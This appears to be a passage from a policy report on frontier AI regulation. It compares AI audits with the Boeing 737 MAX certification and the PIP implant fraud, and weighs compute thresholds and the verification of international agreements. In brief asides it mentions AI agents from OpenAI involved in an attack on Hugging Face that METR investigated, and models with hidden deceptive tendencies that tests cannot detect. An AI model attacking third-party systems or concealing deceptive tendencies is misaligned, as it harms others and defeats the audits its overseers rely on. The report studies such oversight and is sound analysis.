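Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing did not have to report that its own test pilot had taken more than twice as long.

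The representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

More inspectors at the FAA might not have solved the problem, because the agency's managers sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed.

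Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were themselves defective. If so, the MAX is only partly an enforcement failure. The FAA's representatives at Boeing withheld information that the agency needed, but some of the rules allowed them to.

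The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) summarized a reform bill in September 2020, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf, and bars manufacturers from interfering with their work. Congress still let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees, probably because the FAA could not have replaced so many of Boeing's engineers.

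The requirement for a modern system to rank cockpit warnings soon proved hard to maintain. The Act required such a system on any airliner certified after December 2022. The MAX lacked one because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing it was impractical and too expensive. When two further versions of the MAX were not certified by that date, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes.

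### Inspectors who work for the company

Frontier developers test most of their own models and write the risk summaries that regulators read. The outside auditors that Illinois will require depend on developers for their fees. An inspector's dependence on the company being inspected can do harm even when the inspector's judgement is good. In the case of the MAX, some of Boeing's representatives recognised the danger, but the regulator never heard about it.

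Adding more inspectors from the same company may not help much. If four employees each had an independent 30 percent chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

But if all four fear the same manager, they may all speak or all stay silent, and the chance falls back towards 30 percent. An AI standard could avoid relying on their courage by listing results that go straight to the regulator, such as any test in which a safeguard against weapons assistance failed. The employee would then follow a routine procedure instead of deciding whether to accuse the company.

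Boeing could not sell the MAX without a certificate, and the FAA could have demanded more evidence before granting it. Frontier AI developers in the United States and Europe can generally release a model without a regulator's approval. Boeing's representatives also had a formal duty to act for the regulator. AI developers' employees have no such duty, so in this respect the developers have even more control over inspection than Boeing did.

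Aircraft failures are also much easier to notice and stop than AI failures. News of the 737 MAX crashes spread within hours, and investigators could use flight data to identify the cause. A victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used, or even that the attacker used one. The FAA could ground every MAX in the country with one order, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

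### PIP's breast implants

European law has placed breast implants in the highest-risk class of medical devices since September 2003. To sell them, PIP needed a "notified body" to approve its design and its quality management system. Notified bodies are independent certifiers, usually private, that the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company. The AI Act also relies on notified bodies for the conformity assessment of some high-risk systems.

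TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP was filling at least some of them with undeclared industrial silicone.

In *PIP breast implants* (2023), the certifier TÜV Rheinland says that PIP supplied complete paperwork for the approved silicone and systematically hid signs of any other. It says European rules required it to certify PIP's quality system but did not require it to test the product. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud, including fraud against TÜV Rheinland.

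French authorities found the silicone in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants, and many later had them removed. PIP became insolvent, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who claimed €40,000 in Germany. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't buying the approved silicone. These are documents too, but they come from ordinary business with suppliers, so they are harder to falsify than a file a company prepares for its certifier.

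In February 2017, in answer to the German court's questions, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations. The EU court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the question of when patients could claim damages from a certifier to national law.

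A certifier that announces its visits and reads only the files it is given will seldom find evidence of fraud, so its duty to respond to such evidence will seldom apply. The ruling therefore left certifiers with little legal reason to look for fraud.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should pay. The company counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, even though PIP had deceived it.

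The system's weaknesses were known before the fraud came to light in 2010. In 2008, the European Commission received 200 responses to a consultation on medical devices. The Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) records unanimous support for improving how notified bodies worked. Some respondents wanted an industry-financed fund to pay certifiers, so that manufacturers would not pay them directly. But most thought it was too early for another reform because earlier changes had not yet taken effect.

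After the scandal, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) advised certifiers on how to conduct audits, including unannounced visits. The PIP case also heavily influenced the revision of the law, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires certifiers to visit without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

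Stricter EU rules for medical devices created a shortage of certifiers. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because the certifiers, called notified bodies, could not process the applications in time. A law that required thorough AI audits before there were enough qualified auditors could easily lead to a similar postponement.

### Checks that stop at the documents

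Many of the duties on AI developers require them to produce documents, such as safety frameworks, safety cases and quality management procedures. An auditor can read these without running the model. Document checks work reasonably well against honest mistakes. For example, a reviewer may notice that a careful developer forgot to test its model in languages other than English. But the checks work badly against a company that doesn't do what its documents describe.

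A few product tests would probably have caught PIP. If half its implants contained the wrong silicone, a certifier that tested five at random would have had about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) of missing the fraud. The certifier would have had to choose the implants itself, since PIP could have supplied five good ones.

An AI model is easier to check than an implant in one respect, because every copy of its parameters is identical, while implants vary from batch to batch. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and later confirm that the developer was using the same file. But a developer can weaken a filter or change the model's instructions without changing the parameters, so the auditor would also need to record the filters and instructions, and repeat the check whenever they changed.

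The comparison is weaker when nobody knows how to test the product. A chemist can identify industrial silicone, but there is no reliable test for a model's hidden tendency to deceive. Records of how the developer trained and monitored the model may be some of the best evidence available on such a risk. Auditors should then prefer records that the developer produced for its own use, such as training logs and internal incident reports, for the same reason that Schmitt pointed to the invoices.

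### Aviation's long-run record

These cases may be weak evidence that the weaknesses they share cause failure, because all of them ended in failure. A study of only patients who died might find that nearly all of them had seen a doctor, but that wouldn't show that doctors are dangerous. A fairer test is whether the same weaknesses also exist in a system with a good record.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one commercial airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

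American regulators delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for decades before the MAX, while flying was becoming much safer. So using inspectors who depend on the company doesn't reliably lead to disasters. But the improvement doesn't show that delegation is harmless, because better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also made flying safer.

Three failures can show how a detailed rule breaks down, but not how often. Suppose company employees inspected 1,000 aircraft designs and missed a fatal flaw in two of them, while government inspectors checked 100 designs and missed a fatal flaw in one. The company inspectors would have missed twice as many flaws, but at one-fifth the rate. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the failures at Boeing and PIP don't justify rejecting every audit that a developer pays for.

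Aviation has other checks that can make up for a weak inspector. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, pilots and mechanics report faults, and foreign regulators can ground an aircraft on their own authority. Airlines have a strong interest in buying safe aircraft because crashes can put passengers off flying with them. Several of these checks failed with the MAX because Boeing had kept information from the people who needed it, including pilots, who could hardly report problems with software they didn't know existed.

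Frontier AI has few of these checks so far, and it can't acquire them quite as aviation did. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators have learned from decades of crashes. AI developers release new models every few months, and learning about the worst risks from repeated catastrophes would do too much harm.

It could still learn from smaller incidents. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face resembled an accident inquiry, since an outside body examined what OpenAI's agents had done and published its findings. But METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation because, unlike American air accident investigators, who can issue subpoenas, it has no power to demand evidence.

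## What to do when the criteria conflict

A feature that helps a standard on one criterion can hurt it on another. The drafter then has to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other, and strengths elsewhere can't make up for some weaknesses. The clearest example is the amount of computation ("compute") used to train a model, which most frontier AI laws use as their trigger.

### Why legislators chose training compute

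CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the advantages of a training-compute threshold. For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A regulator can also apply the threshold before anyone has tested the model. The most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts small developers, who would otherwise be likely opponents.

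The weakness of thresholds based on training compute is technical. Capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that training compute is even further removed from risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

The European Union and California chose different compute thresholds as their compromises. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties under the AI Act but none under SB 53.

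Neither figure marks a known level of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research has found models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, which used the same figure, mostly wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. For a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations, two assumed rates of improvement give these results:

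| Improvement per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

California's threshold would stop covering this capability almost immediately, because any improvement in training efficiency would let a developer reach the capability with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Europe's lower threshold would cover it for another one or two years.

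Computation spent after training makes the problem worse. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to work. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. That is a tenth of even the EU AI Act's threshold, which doesn't count computation spent on answering questions.

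Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. Developers used to use about 99 percent of it for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in 2025 put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. Some of those stages use data that another model generated. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if generating the data counts as training, so whether SB 53 covers the model depends on whether it does. Two states with the same threshold could count it differently. Regulators also rely mostly on developers' own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

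### Too many models as well as too few

Efficient models fall below a fixed threshold, but as training runs grow, more and more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many will do so. It projects that the world's computing power for AI will grow about fourfold each year, then divides the part spent on training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

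| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year (6 to 35) |

The median forecast implies about 135 more models above 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four years, or roughly 37 a year. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the European AI Office's staff could test about 20 a year. The AI Act will not cover all of these models, because some will never be sold in Europe.

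A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that was just as dangerous as before could stop being covered because another developer had trained a bigger one. A developer might also not know how much computation its rivals had used, so it could not tell whether the law applied to it.

### Other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators without technical training can understand it. Regulating companies can also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method.

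For a laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and sells nothing, AI research spending is a better test than revenue, which California and New York use. But a small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous model would escape both tests. Companies could also dispute which salaries and computers count as AI research, though auditors already deal with similar questions for tax credits.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous capability. That would follow the risk most closely, but it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also rejects evaluations as the main trigger, because they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose.

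The AI Act lets the Commission make an exception to the compute threshold by designating a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations. Designation can cover a specialised model that any sensible compute threshold would miss, but someone at the Commission has to notice the model and defend the decision.

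The conflict is much less serious if regulators use compute only to determine which developers must test their models, and use the test results to determine which safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends roughly this approach. A regulator could then set the compute threshold low, because the developer of a harmless model above it would only have to do some testing and paperwork. If crossing the threshold meant a ban on release, the burden on that developer would be far greater.

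### Stricter standards or acceptable ones

Suppose a company can choose between two standards. Under one, outsiders audit it every quarter, and it can't start a large training run without strong evidence of safety. Under the other, it audits itself, decides what counts as dangerous and reports anything that meets its own definition. The company will probably prefer the second, which reduces risk less.

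Usefulness and acceptability often conflict, but not always. Developers want to protect their models from theft for commercial reasons, so a security standard can be both useful and welcome. Convincing evidence of a danger can also make a strict standard more acceptable. The trade-off is strongest for voluntary standards, because a company that can choose among several will tend to pick the least demanding. A law removes that choice, but it still needs enough political support to pass.

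Weak standards may crowd out strong ones. Passing a weak law uses up political attention, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with the problem. If so, whether to accept a weak law depends on how much it reduces the chance of passing a strong one.

For example, suppose that a strong law would be worth 10 units of benefit and a weak one 1, and that the weak one could pass today. If holding out gives a 20 percent chance of the strong law later, holding out is worth 2 units. Passing the weak law now is worth

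1 + 9*q*,

where *q* is the chance that the strong law later replaces it. If *q* is still 20 percent, passing the weak law is worth 2.8 units and is clearly better. If *q* falls to 5 percent, it is worth 1.45 and holding out is better. The two are equal when *q* is about 11 percent, so the weak law has to cut the chance of the strong one almost in half before it does more harm than good. The calculation also ignores any harm that the weak law prevents in the meantime, which would favour passing it.

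American experience supports both sides. New York's governor used SB 53 as the model for a weaker RAISE Act, which suggests crowding out. But Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits less than a year after California passed one without them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI also claims that over two years all three leading companies retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, which would weaken any law that relies on those promises.

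A sponsor can reduce the risk that a weak law crowds out a stronger one by writing it to produce evidence for stricter rules, such as incident reports that the next legislature can cite. A clause that prevents states or regulators from adding duties increases that risk, and its harm may well outweigh the weak law's benefits.

### Careful drafting or speed

Careful drafting can make a standard more precise and give opponents fewer reasons to fight it, but the technology changes while the drafting goes on. Europe's first harmonised AI standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, while a hard mathematics test went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. A committee that chose such a test at the start of its work could need to replace it twice before publishing the standard.

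Working faster also has drawbacks. Europe's Code of Practice, for example, was quicker to write but gives developers no presumption of conformity. How fast to draft each part of a standard should depend on how quickly that part will go out of date. A rule on who must sign a safety report can last for decades, so it is worth drafting slowly, but a list of test questions needs an editor who can replace it at short notice.

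### Three ways to combine the criteria

An analyst with several proposals needs a way to turn three judgments into one recommendation. The proposals below have illustrative scores from 0 to 10, which are assumptions and not measurements:

| Proposal | Technical soundness | Political acceptability | Administrative workability | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
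| Accredited outsiders test for named capabilities before release | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Government testers must approve every release | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion and adds the results. With equal weights, the published frameworks get the highest total, even though they would hardly reduce the risk, because they score high on politics and administration.

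A pass mark rules out any proposal that scores below it on any criterion. With a mark of 5, only the outside tests pass.

An analyst can also apply the criteria as a sequence of tests. If technical soundness comes first, the published frameworks fail, and nobody needs to study their administration. Government approval then fails the political test. The result is the same as with pass marks, but the analyst does less work. Some analysts instead choose the proposal that does best on the most important criterion and use the others only to break ties. That method would choose government approval here, even though it has little chance of adoption.

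Changing the weights doesn't repair the sum. Suppose technical soundness gets a weight of *w* and the other two criteria share the rest equally. The weighted scores are

9 − 7*w* for the published frameworks,

6 for the outside tests, and

3.5 + 4.5*w* for government approval.

The published frameworks rank first if *w* is below about 43 percent, and government approval ranks first if *w* is above about 56 percent. An analyst who cared a great deal about safety and set *w* at 60 percent would therefore recommend government approval, the proposal least likely to become law.

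Adding the scores is misleading because a standard has to succeed on all three criteria to reduce risk. A sound test, for example, prevents nothing if no legislature adopts it. If each score were a probability of success in tenths, and the three were independent, the chance of succeeding on all three would be their product. That is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16 percent, for the published frameworks, 22 percent for the outside tests and 8 percent for government approval. In practice the probabilities are rarely independent, because a demanding standard is often harder both to pass into law and to enforce.

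When the criteria conflict, the best approach is to set a pass mark for each one, which follows from Majone's idea of a constraint. Differences above the pass marks are ordinary advantages and drawbacks that an analyst can trade against each other, so a weighted sum or a break-even analysis is a reasonable way to choose between two proposals that both pass.

Pass marks have drawbacks too. If the pass mark is 5, a proposal that scores 4.9 fails even though it isn't meaningfully worse than one that scores 5.1, especially when the scores are guesses. Every proposal may also fail. The analyst should then report which constraint would be easiest to relax, because the lack of a passing proposal doesn't show that doing nothing is safe.

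The order in which the criteria are checked also matters, because a proposal rejected on political grounds first never gets the technical study that might have won it support. Checking politics first is tempting because a sponsor can often count votes in a week, while a technical study takes months.

### Grades for verifying an international agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, graded dozens of ways to do this. They considered three aims: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirming that test results are genuine. They assumed that a state might be willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat.

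Each method gets an estimated time for design and implementation and one of three grades:

- "High" means there is no major technological obstacle.
- "Medium" means it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.
- "Low" means it is either particularly intractable politically or a very difficult technological project.

All the grades assume worldwide political will comparable to what the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

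The trouble is that a "Low" grade doesn't tell a government whether to hire engineers or diplomats. It is also odd to assume overwhelming political will and then mark a method down for being politically intractable. The notes on individual methods make it possible to separate the two difficulties:

| Method | Grade and time | Technical difficulty | Political difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the owner and location of every AI chip | High, under 1 year | No major obstacle | Owners must disclose what they have |
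| Inspect military factories for new weapons | High, 2 to 4 years | No major obstacle | Political will and loss of privacy are probably a large barrier |
| Let inspectors read developers' code | Medium, 1 to 2 years | Not particularly difficult | Inspectors need a lot of access, which puts secrets at risk |
| Block the operations that chips use for training | Low, 2 to 15 years | May be impossible | Developers could no longer write some of their own software |
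| Identify training by the numerical precision of the calculations | Low, under 1 year | The difference is too unreliable | Inspectors need relatively little access |

(The political entries for registration, blocked operations and numerical precision are inferences from how the methods work.)

Both methods graded "Low" in the table have technical problems, but the most obvious political problems belong to methods graded "High" or "Medium". A government that used these grades to decide where to start could therefore begin by asking a rival to open its weapons factories. Separate technical and political grades would have shown that the engineering was easy but the negotiation very hard.

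Grading technical and political feasibility separately would also show where technical effort can replace diplomatic effort, or the reverse, which a single grade for each method hides. For example, inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres and counting them, which needs permission but no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, which is less intrusive but would take at least two years to make secure. A government with good diplomatic relations might choose inspections, while one that distrusts its rivals might pay for the research.

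Ansari's ratings of twenty ways to govern AI models in use come closer to what is needed because they separate whether the technology exists from whether it would withstand an opponent. Fifteen of the twenty methods already had their basic technology in commercial use, but none was adequate against a capable state that was running the model itself. A single score for each method could not have shown both results.

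Ansari also had a second person rate seven of the methods. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their agreement was substantial by one common statistic (0.74) but only moderate by a stricter version (0.53). This is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between grades.

These grades assume political will, so they show only what governments could verify if they already wanted an agreement. Koonin (2026) is more sceptical and argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. However, better verification could make governments more willing to sign, so a method that is politically infeasible today may still deserve research.

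### Designs that ease the conflicts

Legislators can avoid some of these choices by deciding different parts of a standard at different times, but each way of doing this has drawbacks.

A legislature can phase in duties, starting with those that people can already meet and delaying the rest. The EU did this in 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but left in force the bans on certain practices and the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Phasing leaves people less protected in the meantime and gives opponents more time to seek another delay. A legislature can recover part of the loss by requiring companies to keep records from the first day, so that if audits begin two years later, auditors can examine those two years as well.

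A regulator with the power to update the trigger can correct for drift more quickly than a legislature can amend the law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of Parliament, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, so the legislature has to make them.

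A regulator with this power must first decide what the threshold is for. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering models with the same capability, if efficiency improves threefold a year. It would have to raise it to about 2 × 10²⁷, roughly 180 times higher, to keep covering only the largest models, if training runs grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. A proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ makes sense for the second purpose but would defeat the first. If the law doesn't state the purpose, companies will lobby for the higher number and safety groups for the lower one, and both can claim to be only keeping the law up to date.

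American law makes it riskier to rely on an agency's power to change a threshold. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two legal changes: courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions doctrine" an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to grant this power explicitly, and preferably say in which direction and by how much the agency may change the threshold.

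A review date requires legislators or officials to reconsider a standard, and it should come sooner when the drift is faster. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a review after four years will come more than two years after the capability in the earlier example fell below even the European threshold. A review can also end with no action. A sunset clause forces a decision because the rule expires unless the legislature renews it, but opponents then need only block the renewal. This is a serious risk for protection against rare catastrophes, because a few quiet years can make a useful rule look unnecessary. It would be safer to have a stricter default replace the trigger when it expires, so that the companies themselves want the review.

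Finally, a legislature can impose a broad duty and leave the technical detail to someone else. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) favours starting with principles for frontier AI and adding specific rules as people learn which ones work. This suits a field where the right tests are unknown, and it is easier to agree on "keep the risk of catastrophe low" than on a numerical limit. But until someone writes the detail, developers don't know what compliance means, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. It also leaves the hardest political decisions to unelected people.

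A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes binding rules under a government agency's supervision, could write the detail. American stockbrokers already have one. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body for AI, and describes a design in which every frontier developer would have to belong. The body would enforce its own rules, and a developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

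Such a body could pay salaries that a government can't and replace an outdated test within weeks. The danger is that the companies would control it, and with so few frontier developers, two or three could dominate. Lawfare's answer is to design the body's governance and its relationship with the agency carefully. For that to work, the agency would need enough experts to recognise a weak rule, and the power to reject it and write its own. The government would therefore still have to hire some scarce specialists, which the arrangement was meant to avoid.
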